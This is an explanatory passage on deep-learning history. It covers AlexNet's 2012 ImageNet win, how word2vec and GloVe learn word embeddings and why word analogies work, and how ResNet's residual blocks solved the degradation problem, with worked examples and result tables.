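Dropout switches off each unit in a layer with a probability of one half whenever the network processes a training example, so a unit cannot rely on a few particular others. In testing, all the units are active and the network halves their outputs to compensate. Krizhevsky and colleagues applied dropout to the first two fully connected layers, which contain about 90% of the weights. This roughly doubled the number of training steps. They report substantial overfitting without dropout but again give no figure for it.

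Later researchers abandoned the two-card split and response normalisation, which were second and third in the original order of importance. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* leaves out both as historical artefacts, and Johnson also notes that response normalisation is no longer used.

The gains reported for the two-GPU network, response normalisation and overlapping pooling add up to only a 2.7-point reduction in top-5 error, far less than AlexNet's lead in the contest. Most of the lead probably came from simply training a large convolutional network on so many images, which ReLUs, data augmentation and dropout made practical.

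### The contest result

Krizhevsky and colleagues achieved the winning error rate of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks. They trained five on the contest's images and first trained the other two on all of ImageNet as it stood in autumn 2011. The table combines the official results from ImageNet with the single-network figure from the paper.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, seven networks, two with extra training data | 15.3% |
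| AlexNet, five networks, contest data only | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| University of Tokyo (runner-up) | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and Inria | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| Xerox and Inria, second team | 34.5% |

The single-network figure comes from the validation images, a separate set whose labels the entrants had. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so this figure is comparable with the others.

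AlexNet's 16.4% error is probably the fairest figure to compare with the runner-up's, because the Tokyo team also combined several classifiers. Lists of past winners often use this figure, including the one in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so AlexNet's winning error appears as 15.3% in some sources and 16.4% in others.

AlexNet's lead was large by any of these measures. The next four teams were within 3.4 points of one another, and a single AlexNet was eight points ahead of the best of them. AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's analysis, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones. It also won the contest's second task, marking where the object was, with an error of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%.

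AlexNet also lowered the best published top-5 error on other sets of images. On the 2010 contest images, the error fell from 25.7% to 17.0%. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a slightly larger AlexNet lowered it from 60.9% to 40.9%.

### How the runner-up used hand-designed features

The Tokyo team, which entered as ISI, computed four kinds of feature from patches all over each picture. One, called SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes, and a second does the same for colour. A third compares each pixel with its neighbours to capture texture, and the fourth summarises the broad layout of shapes. For each kind, the team measured how a picture's patches differed from a statistical model of typical patches. This produced a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector. Oxford's system also used Fisher vectors, each containing 135,000 numbers.

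A linear classifier then multiplied each number by a learned weight and added up the results to get a score for each category. The Tokyo team trained one classifier for each kind of feature, then learned how much weight to give each one. Without this last step, the error would have been 27.0% instead of 26.2%.

The features that designers chose could be very specific. In a separate contest on dog breeds, the University of Jena's team wanted to examine the dogs' heads, so they wrote a detector that searched for three circles forming a triangle, which would be the eyes and nose. It found many of the heads but failed when the dog had dark fur or the light was poor.

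Hand-designed systems were also improving slowly. According to Johnson, the winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the 2012 runner-up did no better than the previous year's winner.

### Was any of it new?

Most of AlexNet's parts already existed. Yann LeCun had shown in the late 1980s that convolutional networks could read handwritten digits, and the ImageNet data had been available since 2009. ReLUs came from a 2010 paper that Hinton co-wrote, and dropout came from a paper by his group earlier in 2012.

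Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards before AlexNet. In *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, Raschka traces the practice back to 2006. The closest predecessor came from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) presented a fast convolutional network that learned its features instead of having them designed by hand. The network, later known as DanNet, won four image-recognition contests. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported that their networks could match human performance on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

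Krizhevsky and colleagues cited both papers and noted that their two-card design resembled the Swiss one. AlexNet's larger citation count is therefore the result of later researchers choosing which paper to cite, not of Krizhevsky's team hiding a predecessor.

They had reason to choose AlexNet, because the earlier victories had not settled the main dispute in computer vision. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". Neural networks' success with digits and traffic signs did not convince researchers who doubted them, since these are much simpler and more uniform than the objects in ordinary photographs.

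The winners of a dispute may exaggerate how wrong their opponents were, but Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was one of the sceptics, gives a similar account in *Communications of the ACM*. He had told Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets its researchers used. ImageNet was such a dataset. DanNet's contests used smaller datasets, and its results "were not able to move the field" (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

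The objection is right about the parts, and AlexNet's makers largely accept it. They give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and say the ImageNet data was essential and had been missing until then. They themselves made a network of this size work on data of this size, which showed that learned features could beat designed ones on a test the sceptics respected. This took a lot of engineering. Hsu recounts that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house. It is unknown whether DanNet could have done as well, because the Swiss group did not enter in 2012.

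### How fast the field switched

When Krizhevsky presented the result at a conference in Florence in October 2012, veteran researchers were unconvinced, according to Hsu, though LeCun called it a turning point. The contest's entrants changed their methods within a year. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records that the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in 2010–2012 combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

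The winning top-5 error also fell quickly, from 11.7% in 2013 to 6.7% in 2014, and ResNet lowered it again in 2015. One 2013 network was essentially a larger AlexNet, with smaller filters in the first layer and more filters in later ones. Johnson describes the design method as "more trial and error".

Hand-designed features lasted longer in object detection than in the task AlexNet had won most clearly. In object detection, a system has to find every object in a picture and mark its position. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* also lists an entry with hand-designed features that scored 0.196, just ahead of a convolutional network from New York University with 0.194.

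AlexNet's citations grew much more slowly than its use in the contest. According to Johnson's lecture, AlexNet received 284 citations in 2013, when most contest teams had already adopted its approach, and 942 in 2014. The yearly figure reached 14,951 in 2018, after the contest had ended. A few dozen specialist teams can change a field's methods without adding much to a citation count. Most of AlexNet's citations came from the far larger number of researchers who took up deep learning after those teams did.

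### The source code

Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code for running convolutional networks on graphics cards alongside the 2012 paper, so other groups did not have to write their own. The code for AlexNet itself took much longer to appear. Google owned that code because it had bought the company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton founded. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum, asked Krizhevsky in 2020 about releasing it, and the museum then spent five years negotiating with Google.

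The museum released the code on 20 March 2025. Part of the work was identifying the right version, because several existed and many programs called "AlexNet" online are recreations based on the paper. The original should help settle details that the paper gets wrong, such as the width of the input image.

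## What are word embeddings, and how did word2vec and GloVe make them standard?

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. Programs learn embeddings from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. AlexNet could start from pixel values, which already carry some information because similar colours have similar numbers. Words have no such starting point, because it is usually hard to tell what a word means from its spelling.

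### From word codes to word vectors

The simplest way to feed a word to a neural network is a one-hot code, which has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of five words, "cat" might be [0, 1, 0, 0, 0] and "dog" [0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. The codes for any two words differ in two places, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "tax". The codes therefore don't help the network apply what it has learned about cats to dogs.

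In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the first of the two word2vec papers, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) wrote that many language systems still treated words as arbitrary codes. They did so because this was simple and robust, and because simple models trained on huge amounts of text often beat complex models trained on less. But that approach needed more text than some tasks had. Speech recognition, for example, often had only a few million words of good transcripts.

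Embeddings rely on the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. People feed cats and dogs and take them to the vet, so the words around "cat" and "dog" overlap far more than those around "cat" and "tax".

Researchers had represented words as vectors long before word2vec. Latent semantic analysis, which dates from around 1990, counts how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the table of counts into a short vector for each word. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model in 2003 that predicted the next word from the previous few and learned a vector for each word in the process. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained vectors by having a network rank real text above corrupted text, then used them in several language tasks.

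These neural methods were slow. In the second word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues report that Collobert and Weston's vectors took two months to train. Their own largest model took one day to train on about 30 billion words.

### The two word2vec designs

Most of the computation in a network like Bengio's happens in a hidden layer between the word vectors and the prediction. With eight context words, vectors of 300 numbers and 500 hidden units, that layer has 8 × 300 × 500 = 1.2 million weights, and every training example uses all of them. Word2vec has no hidden layer. Mikolov's team accepted that the simpler model might represent the data less precisely, because they could train it on much more text.

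One design, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, so the neighbours' order makes no difference. The team got its best results with four words on each side. A model with 300-number vectors and a million-word vocabulary uses about 8,400 weights per example by the first paper's formula, less than 1% of the number in the hidden layer described above.

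The other design, skip-gram, predicts each neighbour separately from the word in the middle. In "the cat drank milk", with a window of one word on each side, "cat" gives two training pairs, (cat, the) and (cat, drank). The first paper used windows of up to ten words. The program chose the window size at random for each word, so close neighbours appeared in training more often than distant ones.

### How skip-gram learns

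Skip-gram gives every word two vectors. It uses one, *v*, when the word is in the middle and the other, *u*, when the word is a neighbour. To measure how well a middle word *w* and a neighbour *c* match, it takes their dot product, *u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>, which multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the results. Softmax, the formula that AlexNet uses for its 1,000 categories, then turns the matches into probabilities:

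p(*c* given *w*) = exp(*u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) ÷ the sum of exp(*u*<sub>x</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) over every word *x* in the vocabulary

Training adjusts the vectors to make the average logarithm of this probability as high as possible across all the pairs in the text.

The sum makes this impractical. The second paper's main experiments used a vocabulary of 692,000 words, so every training pair would have needed 692,000 dot products, and the training text contained a billion words. One remedy, the hierarchical softmax, arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and predicts a series of left or right turns. Reaching a word in a balanced tree of that size takes only about 20 turns, and word2vec's version gives common words shorter paths.

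Mikolov and colleagues also proposed a simpler remedy, negative sampling. Instead of asking which of 692,000 words is next to "cat", the program learns to tell real pairs from made-up ones. For each real pair it draws *k* random words as false neighbours and minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(*u*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) − the sum of log σ(−*u*<sub>n</sub> · *v*<sub>w</sub>) over the *k* random words *n*

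Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the real pair has a high dot product and the false pairs have low ones. With *k* = 5, each training pair needs six dot products. The team recommended 5 to 20 random words for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. The trained model no longer gives proper probabilities for the next word, but the team only wanted the vectors.

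The program draws each word as a false neighbour in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so it draws a word 10,000 times as common as another only 1,000 times as often. The team found this power by experiment and gave no theoretical reason for it. On every task they tried, it worked better than drawing words in direct proportion to their frequency or drawing all words equally often.

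Another problem is that very common words provide little information about the words near them. Seeing "France" near "Paris" is informative, but almost every word occurs near "the". Word2vec therefore skips each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t ÷ f), where *f* is the word's share of the text and *t* is a threshold of about 0.00001. This removes about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text, and none of the occurrences of a word whose share is below the threshold.

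This subsampling cut the training time for negative sampling with five random words from 38 minutes to 14. Mikolov and colleagues say it also made the vectors significantly more accurate, but the improvement was mainly in the hierarchical softmax, whose score on a test of analogies rose from 47% to 55%. The score for negative sampling rose from 59% to 60% with five random words and stayed at 61% with fifteen.

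### One update by hand

Suppose the program reaches the pair "cat" and "drank" in "the cat drank milk" and draws "tax" as its one false neighbour. Each vector has two numbers. The step size is 0.5, 20 times the starting value in the first paper, to make the changes easy to see.

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" as middle word | (1, 0) | (0.63, 0.25) |
| "drank" as neighbour | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
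| "tax" as neighbour | (1, 0) | (0.63, 0) |

Before the update, the dot product of "cat" and "drank" is 0, so the model gives the pair a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 of being real. That probability should be 1, so the error is 0.5. For "cat" and "tax", the dot product is 1 and the probability is 0.73 when it should be 0, so the error is 0.73.

Each neighbour's vector moves along the vector for "cat" by the step size times its error. The vector for "drank" moves towards "cat" and becomes (0, 1) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.25, 1). The vector for "tax" moves away and becomes (1, 0) − 0.5 × 0.73 × (1, 0) = (0.63, 0). The vector for "cat" moves towards the old vector for "drank" and away from the old one for "tax", which gives (0.63, 0.25). The model now gives both pairs a probability of about 0.60, up from 0.50 for the real pair and down from 0.73 for the false one.

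All other vectors stay the same. When the program later reaches "the dog drank water", the same neighbour moves the vector for "dog" in roughly the same direction. After many such updates, "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, even if they never occur in the same sentence.

### GloVe and the link to counting

GloVe counts first and learns afterwards. Pennington and colleagues at Stanford made a table of how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole text, then fitted vectors to the logarithms of the counts. GloVe minimises the sum, over all pairs of words *i* and *j*, of:

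f(X<sub>ij</sub>) × (*w*<sub>i</sub> · *u*<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> − log X<sub>ij</sub>)²

X<sub>ij</sub> is the count for the pair, and b<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are learned numbers that account for how common each word is. The weight f is (X<sub>ij</sub> ÷ 100)<sup>3/4</sup> for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs ten times has a weight of about 0.18. A pair that never occurs has a weight of zero, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

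The logarithms let differences between vectors represent ratios between counts. In the GloVe paper's example, "solid" occurs much more often near "ice" than near "steam", "gas" occurs much more often near "steam" than near "ice", and "water" occurs often near both. The ratios are better than the counts themselves at showing what distinguishes ice from steam.

Word2vec never builds a table of counts, but in 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling fits one indirectly. Take a pair of words that occurs *n* times, when chance alone would produce *m* occurrences, and let *x* be the dot product of their vectors. Over the whole text, training tries to maximise:

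n × log σ(x) + k × m × log σ(−x)

The first term comes from the real occurrences and the second from the random draws. The total is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when n × σ(−x) = k × m × σ(x). Since σ(x) ÷ σ(−x) equals e<sup>x</sup>, the best value is:

x = log(n ÷ m) − log k

The term log(n ÷ m) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, a measure that language researchers had used for decades. If "cat" and "drank" occur together 20 times when chance would give 0.5, their PMI is log 40, or about 3.7. With five random words per pair, training pushes the dot product towards 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1. Skip-gram therefore factorises a huge table of shifted PMI values, meaning that it approximates each value by the dot product of two short vectors.

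The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every entry in the table. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of at most 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so most entries could only be approximate. When skip-gram has to approximate, it fits common pairs more closely than rare ones, because each occurrence of a pair adds to the total training loss.

Using English Wikipedia, they compared skip-gram with two methods based directly on counts. The first subtracted log *k* from each value in the PMI table, replaced negative values with zero, and used the rows as word vectors. The second compressed this modified table with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique. The table below gives each method's best result among three values of *k*. The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings of how alike two words are.

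| Method | Similarity (WordSim353) | Similarity (MEN) | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| PMI table | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| PMI table with SVD | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |

The count-based methods did about as well as skip-gram on similarity, but much worse on grammatical analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram's emphasis on common pairs explained the gap, since words such as "the" and "will" carry a lot of information about grammar.

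The choice of *k* often mattered more than the choice of method. Raising it from 1 to 15 improved skip-gram's score on the mixed analogies from 54.0% to 61.9%, but reduced the SVD score from 56.7% to 34.1%. In a 2015 follow-up, *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan found that much of the advantage of learned vectors came from settings such as subsampling and the 3/4 power, and that count-based methods gained just as much from equivalent settings. With careful tuning, the remaining differences were mostly small and no method was best overall. Word2vec therefore led count-based methods more because it was a fast, well-tuned program than because it used a better principle.

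### The analogy tests

Word2vec is best known for arithmetic with words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The same method solves analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" by computing Greece − Athens + Oslo and finding the word whose vector points in the most similar direction.

Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 such questions for their first paper. There are 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family relations, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The team made the questions by combining pairs from short lists, so they are less varied than their number might imply. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong.

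The team trained four models on the same 320 million words, all with vectors of 640 numbers:

| Model | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural language model | 9% | 36% |
| Neural language model of Bengio's type | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Skip-gram's advantage was almost entirely in meaning. CBOW was slightly better at grammar and hardly better than the older design at meaning.

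The gap with other groups' published vectors was even wider. A skip-gram model trained on 783 million words scored 53.3% overall, compared with 11.0% for Collobert and Weston's vectors. But this was not a fair test of the two methods, because their vectors had only 50 numbers each and skip-gram's had 300. The team's own Bengio-style network scored 50.8% after training on 6 billion words, so the older design could also do well with enough text.

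That network, however, took 14 days to train on about 180 processor cores, and its vectors had only 100 numbers. Skip-gram learned vectors of 1,000 numbers from the same text in two and a half days on about 125 cores, an eighth of the computing time, and scored 65.6%.

Skip-gram did well on analogies but not on every task. In a test where models chose a sentence's missing word from five options, it scored 48.0%, just below the 49% of a method based on latent semantic analysis. Recurrent networks scored 55.4%. Combining them with skip-gram raised this to 58.9%, a record at the time, so skip-gram's vectors held some information that the recurrent networks lacked.

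The arithmetic also makes some odd mistakes. Given that copper goes with "Cu", the model paired uranium with "plutonium" instead of its symbol.

### The excluded words

The usual scoring makes the arithmetic look more precise than it is, because it excludes the question's own words from the possible answers. Mikolov and colleagues stated this rule, but popular accounts of the king and queen example often leave it out.

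A small example shows why the rule matters. Suppose "king" is at (5, 1), "queen" at (4, 2.5), "man" at (1, 1) and "woman" at (1, 1.5). Then king − man + woman is (5, 1.5), which is much closer to "king" than to "queen". If the program is not allowed to answer "king", it may choose "queen" simply because that is the next closest word, even though the difference between "man" and "woman" has contributed very little.

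Tal Linzen tested this in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016). When the program could answer with a word from the question, accuracy fell sharply in most categories, because the closest word was usually one of those. The scores are still useful for comparing models under the same rule, but they are weaker evidence that a fixed direction in the vectors stands for a relation such as gender.

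The rule also affects a well-known example of social bias. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2016 that word2vec vectors trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the rule prevents a program from giving the same occupation for both sexes. A 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan provides stronger evidence of bias because it measured similarities directly instead of using analogies. In GloVe vectors trained on ordinary web text, it found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were.

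### Where the linear structure comes from

Word2vec is not trained on analogies, so researchers have tried to explain why adding and subtracting its vectors solves them as well as it does. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) set out the conditions that word counts must meet for analogies to hold in skip-gram and GloVe vectors. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved that analogies hold approximately in vectors that factorise PMI, and gave formulas for the errors. Neither paper fully explained why word counts from real text should come close to meeting the conditions.

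*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple explanation for these analogies. The paper describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, feminine or plural, and assumes that each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Because PMI is a logarithm, the effects of the attributes add. The PMI of "king" with any other word is then a royal part plus a gender part plus parts for the other attributes. "King" and "queen" differ only in the gender part, and so do "man" and "woman". Subtracting the PMI values of "queen" from those of "king" therefore gives the same list of numbers as subtracting those of "woman" from those of "man", which makes the analogy exact.

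Real attributes are not independent, but the analogies in the model still held when the researchers added random noise and removed most of the vocabulary. The model also explains the earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers delete from the text every co-occurrence of the words in question, such as "king" with "queen". Gender affects how these words occur with thousands of others, so losing a few pairs makes little difference.

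This explains what the counts contain, but not how training extracts it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly. They also adjusted the weights of word pairs and gave each word one vector instead of two. In this version, the dot product of two words' vectors approximates:

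(p − q) ÷ ½(p + q)

Here *p* is how often the two words occur together and *q* is how often they would by chance. The value is −2 for words that never occur together and approaches 2 for words that occur together far more often than chance. PMI, by contrast, falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so fitting it with equal weight on every pair wastes most of the effort on rare pairs.

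On the analogy test, using vectors of 200 numbers trained on 2 billion words from Wikipedia, word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Direct factorisation of PMI scored 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero. Levy and Goldberg had correctly identified the table that vectors of unlimited length would fit, but training short vectors gives a noticeably different result from the best ordinary approximation of that table.

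The simplified model starts with vectors close to zero and learns one direction at a time, beginning with the strongest pattern in the counts. The time needed to learn a direction of strength λ is about:

(1 ÷ λ) × log(λ ÷ s)

where *s* is the small initial spread of the vectors in that direction. If *s* is 0.0001, a direction of strength 4 takes about 2.6 units of time and one of strength 1 takes about 9.2. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words with the closest vectors had no obvious theme.

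A relation such as the one between "went" and "going" depends mostly on a few of the strong directions. As training adds more directions, the early ones capture more of the relation and the later ones add mostly noise. Karkada and colleagues found that the analogy score can stay high even as the vectors represent the relation less accurately, because the additional directions also spread the words out, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one. They did not test GloVe or train at the largest scales, so it is unclear how far the account applies beyond word2vec.

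### Ready-made vectors and what replaced them

Word2vec spread partly because it was free and easy to run. After the first paper, Mikolov and colleagues released a program that could process billions of words an hour on a single machine. They also released more than 1.4 million vectors for named things such as people and places, trained on more than 100 billion words. The Stanford group published code and vectors for GloVe. A researcher with only a few thousand labelled sentences could download vectors learned from billions of words and use them as the first layer of a network.

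NeurIPS gave its 2023 Test of Time Award, which honours a paper from ten years earlier, to the second word2vec paper. By then, most new language systems no longer used fixed word vectors.

Their main weakness is that each word has only one vector, whatever the sentence. "Bank" has the same vector in an article about rivers as in one about loans. Turnbull (2026), who writes about search engines, gives the example of the word "mary" in an article about Disney. A language model can use the whole article to work out that "poppins" is likely to come next, while word2vec will just as easily suggest words related to nursery rhymes or the church. From 2018, models such as ELMo and BERT instead used the surrounding text to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

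Language models still use a table of embeddings as their first layer. They look up a learned vector for each word or piece of a word, and later layers adjust it to the context. Developers usually train the table along with the rest of the model instead of taking it from word2vec or GloVe.

These tables develop a similar kind of structure. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) tracked the tables of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through training. Both tables soon reflected the meaning and grammar of words. The embeddings of frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" stabilized first, while those of rarer words still partly reflected their random starting values at the end of training.

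## What problem did ResNet solve, and how?

Before ResNet, adding layers beyond a certain depth made a network worse, even on the images it was trained on, which kept researchers from building deeper networks. AlexNet had eight layers in 2012, and by 2015 the leading networks in the ImageNet contest had 16 to 30. Kaiming He and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, trained a 152-layer network by changing the design slightly so that each block of layers adds its input to its output.

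### Why deeper networks got worse

The Microsoft team first tested plain networks, which simply stack one layer on another. On CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in the AlexNet paper to test ReLUs, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. On ImageNet photographs, a 34-layer plain network had a top-1 error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The team called this loss of accuracy in deeper networks the degradation problem.

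The deeper plain networks did worse even on their training images. The 34-layer network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. A deeper network has more weights, which can lead to overfitting, but overfitting doesn't explain this result because an overfitted network does well on its training images.

This is odd, because a deeper network should be able to match a shallower one. If you add 16 layers to a trained 18-layer network, and each new layer passes on its input unchanged, the resulting 34-layer network gives exactly the same answers. Weights at least that good therefore exist for the deeper network, but gradient descent failed to find them. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem.

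Many accounts attribute degradation to vanishing gradients. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), for example, attributes it to gradients that become very small or very large as they pass through the network. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so if each of 34 layers halves the gradient, less than a ten-billionth of it reaches the first layer, whose weights then hardly change.

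Fading signals had been a real obstacle for earlier networks, but He and colleagues thought they were unlikely to explain why deeper plain networks were harder to train. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard average and spread, so the signal does not fade as it moves forward. They also found that the gradients moving backward were a healthy size. The popular explanation that ResNet fixed a fading signal therefore contradicts the paper that introduced it.

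The team did not find the cause. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. The 34-layer plain network had a top-5 error of only 10.0%, so gradient descent was working to some extent.

### The residual block

A residual block computes:

y = F(x) + x

Here *x* is the block's input, *y* is its output and *F* is what its layers compute, usually two convolutions with a ReLU between them. If the ideal output is H(x), the layers of a plain network have to learn H(x) itself, while those of a residual block only have to learn the difference, H(x) − x, because the residual connection adds *x* back. For example, if *x* is 5.0 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers need to produce 0.2.

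In principle, both kinds of network can represent the same functions, but some functions are much easier to learn with residual blocks. The simplest is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 feature maps has 576 weights. To copy one of those maps, it needs a weight of 1 at the centre position for that map and 0 for the other 575. Training would have to find this kind of pattern for every filter in every unneeded layer. In a residual block, training only has to bring *F* to zero for *y* to equal *x*.

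He and colleagues hypothesized that the ideal function, though rarely an exact copy of *x*, is usually closer to a copy than to zero. Small corrections to *x* would then be easier to learn than a whole new function. They measured layer outputs in trained networks and found them generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove that small corrections are the reason the training works.

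The addition requires *x* and F(x) to have the same size. In the few blocks that increase the number of feature maps, the network either pads *x* with zeros or converts it with a small layer of learned weights. The team saw no benefit from blocks with only one layer.

### Plain and residual networks compared

Adding two sets of numbers requires no weights and almost no computation, so a plain network and a residual one can be otherwise identical. The table gives their top-1 errors on ImageNet's validation images.

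| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

With 18 layers, the residual connections made almost no difference to accuracy, though the network learned faster at first. With 34 layers, they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points. The 34-layer residual network also had a much lower training error than the 18-layer one, so the degradation problem had disappeared, at least at this depth. Replacing the plain copies with learned conversions in every shortcut reduced the error a little further, to 24.2%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to the extra weights and kept the plain copies.

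### The bottleneck block

Networks of 50 layers or more needed a block that took less computation, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of the number of maps. The bottleneck block first reduces the number of maps, then applies a 3 × 3 convolution, then restores the original number. The reducing and restoring layers use 1 × 1 filters, which combine the maps at each position without using neighbouring positions.

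| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, from 256 maps to 64 | 256 × 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 × 3, from 64 maps to 64 | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 | 36,864 |
| 1 × 1, from 64 maps to 256 | 64 × 256 | 16,384 |
| Whole block | | 69,632 |

Two ordinary 3 × 3 layers with 256 maps would have 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 1,179,648 weights, about 17 times as many as the bottleneck block. The block also has slightly fewer weights than two 3 × 3 layers with 64 maps, which have 73,728. The plain shortcut matters here because it joins the two wide ends of the block, where a learned conversion would need 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights and nearly double the block's size.

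The next table compares the networks' errors when each network averages its predictions over ten crops of each picture. The computing column gives the number of multiplications needed for one picture. VGG-16 is the 16-layer version of VGG.

| Network | Computing | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.3 billion | 28.1% | 9.3% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.5% | 10.0% |
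| ResNet, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 24.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 3.8 billion | 22.9% | 6.7% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 7.6 billion | 21.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 11.3 billion | 21.4% | 5.7% |

The 152-layer network needs less computing than VGG-16, although it has more than nine times as many layers. The gains in accuracy shrink with depth. Going from 50 layers to 101 lowered the top-1 error by 1.1 points and doubled the computing, while adding another 51 layers lowered the error by only 0.3 points.

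### The 2015 contest

The entry that won the 2015 ImageNet contest combined six ResNets of different depths, two of them with 152 layers, and had a top-5 error of 3.57%. The 2014 winner's error was 6.66%. Part of this improvement came before ResNet, as two other groups of networks had reached 4.94% and 4.82% earlier in 2015. A single 152-layer ResNet did better than either group, with an error of 4.49% on the validation images.

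ResNets also improved object detection. Kaiming He and his colleagues replaced the VGG-16 network in an existing detector, Faster R-CNN, with a 101-layer ResNet. On COCO, a demanding set of images of everyday scenes, the detector's score rose from 21.2 to 27.2, or 28%. This score averages the detector's precision over several standards for how closely its box must match the object. On the older PASCAL VOC 2007 test, where the detector already scored 73.2 with VGG-16, the gain was only 3.2 points.

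The detector was otherwise the same, so the improvement came from the new network. This is weaker evidence for residual connections in particular, because ResNet also differs from VGG-16 in depth and other ways. Still, it showed other researchers that they could improve an existing system by swapping in a ResNet. Systems built on ResNets also won the contest's detection and localisation tasks and two COCO competitions that year.

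### From 110 layers to 1,202

On CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNets fell steadily from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%.

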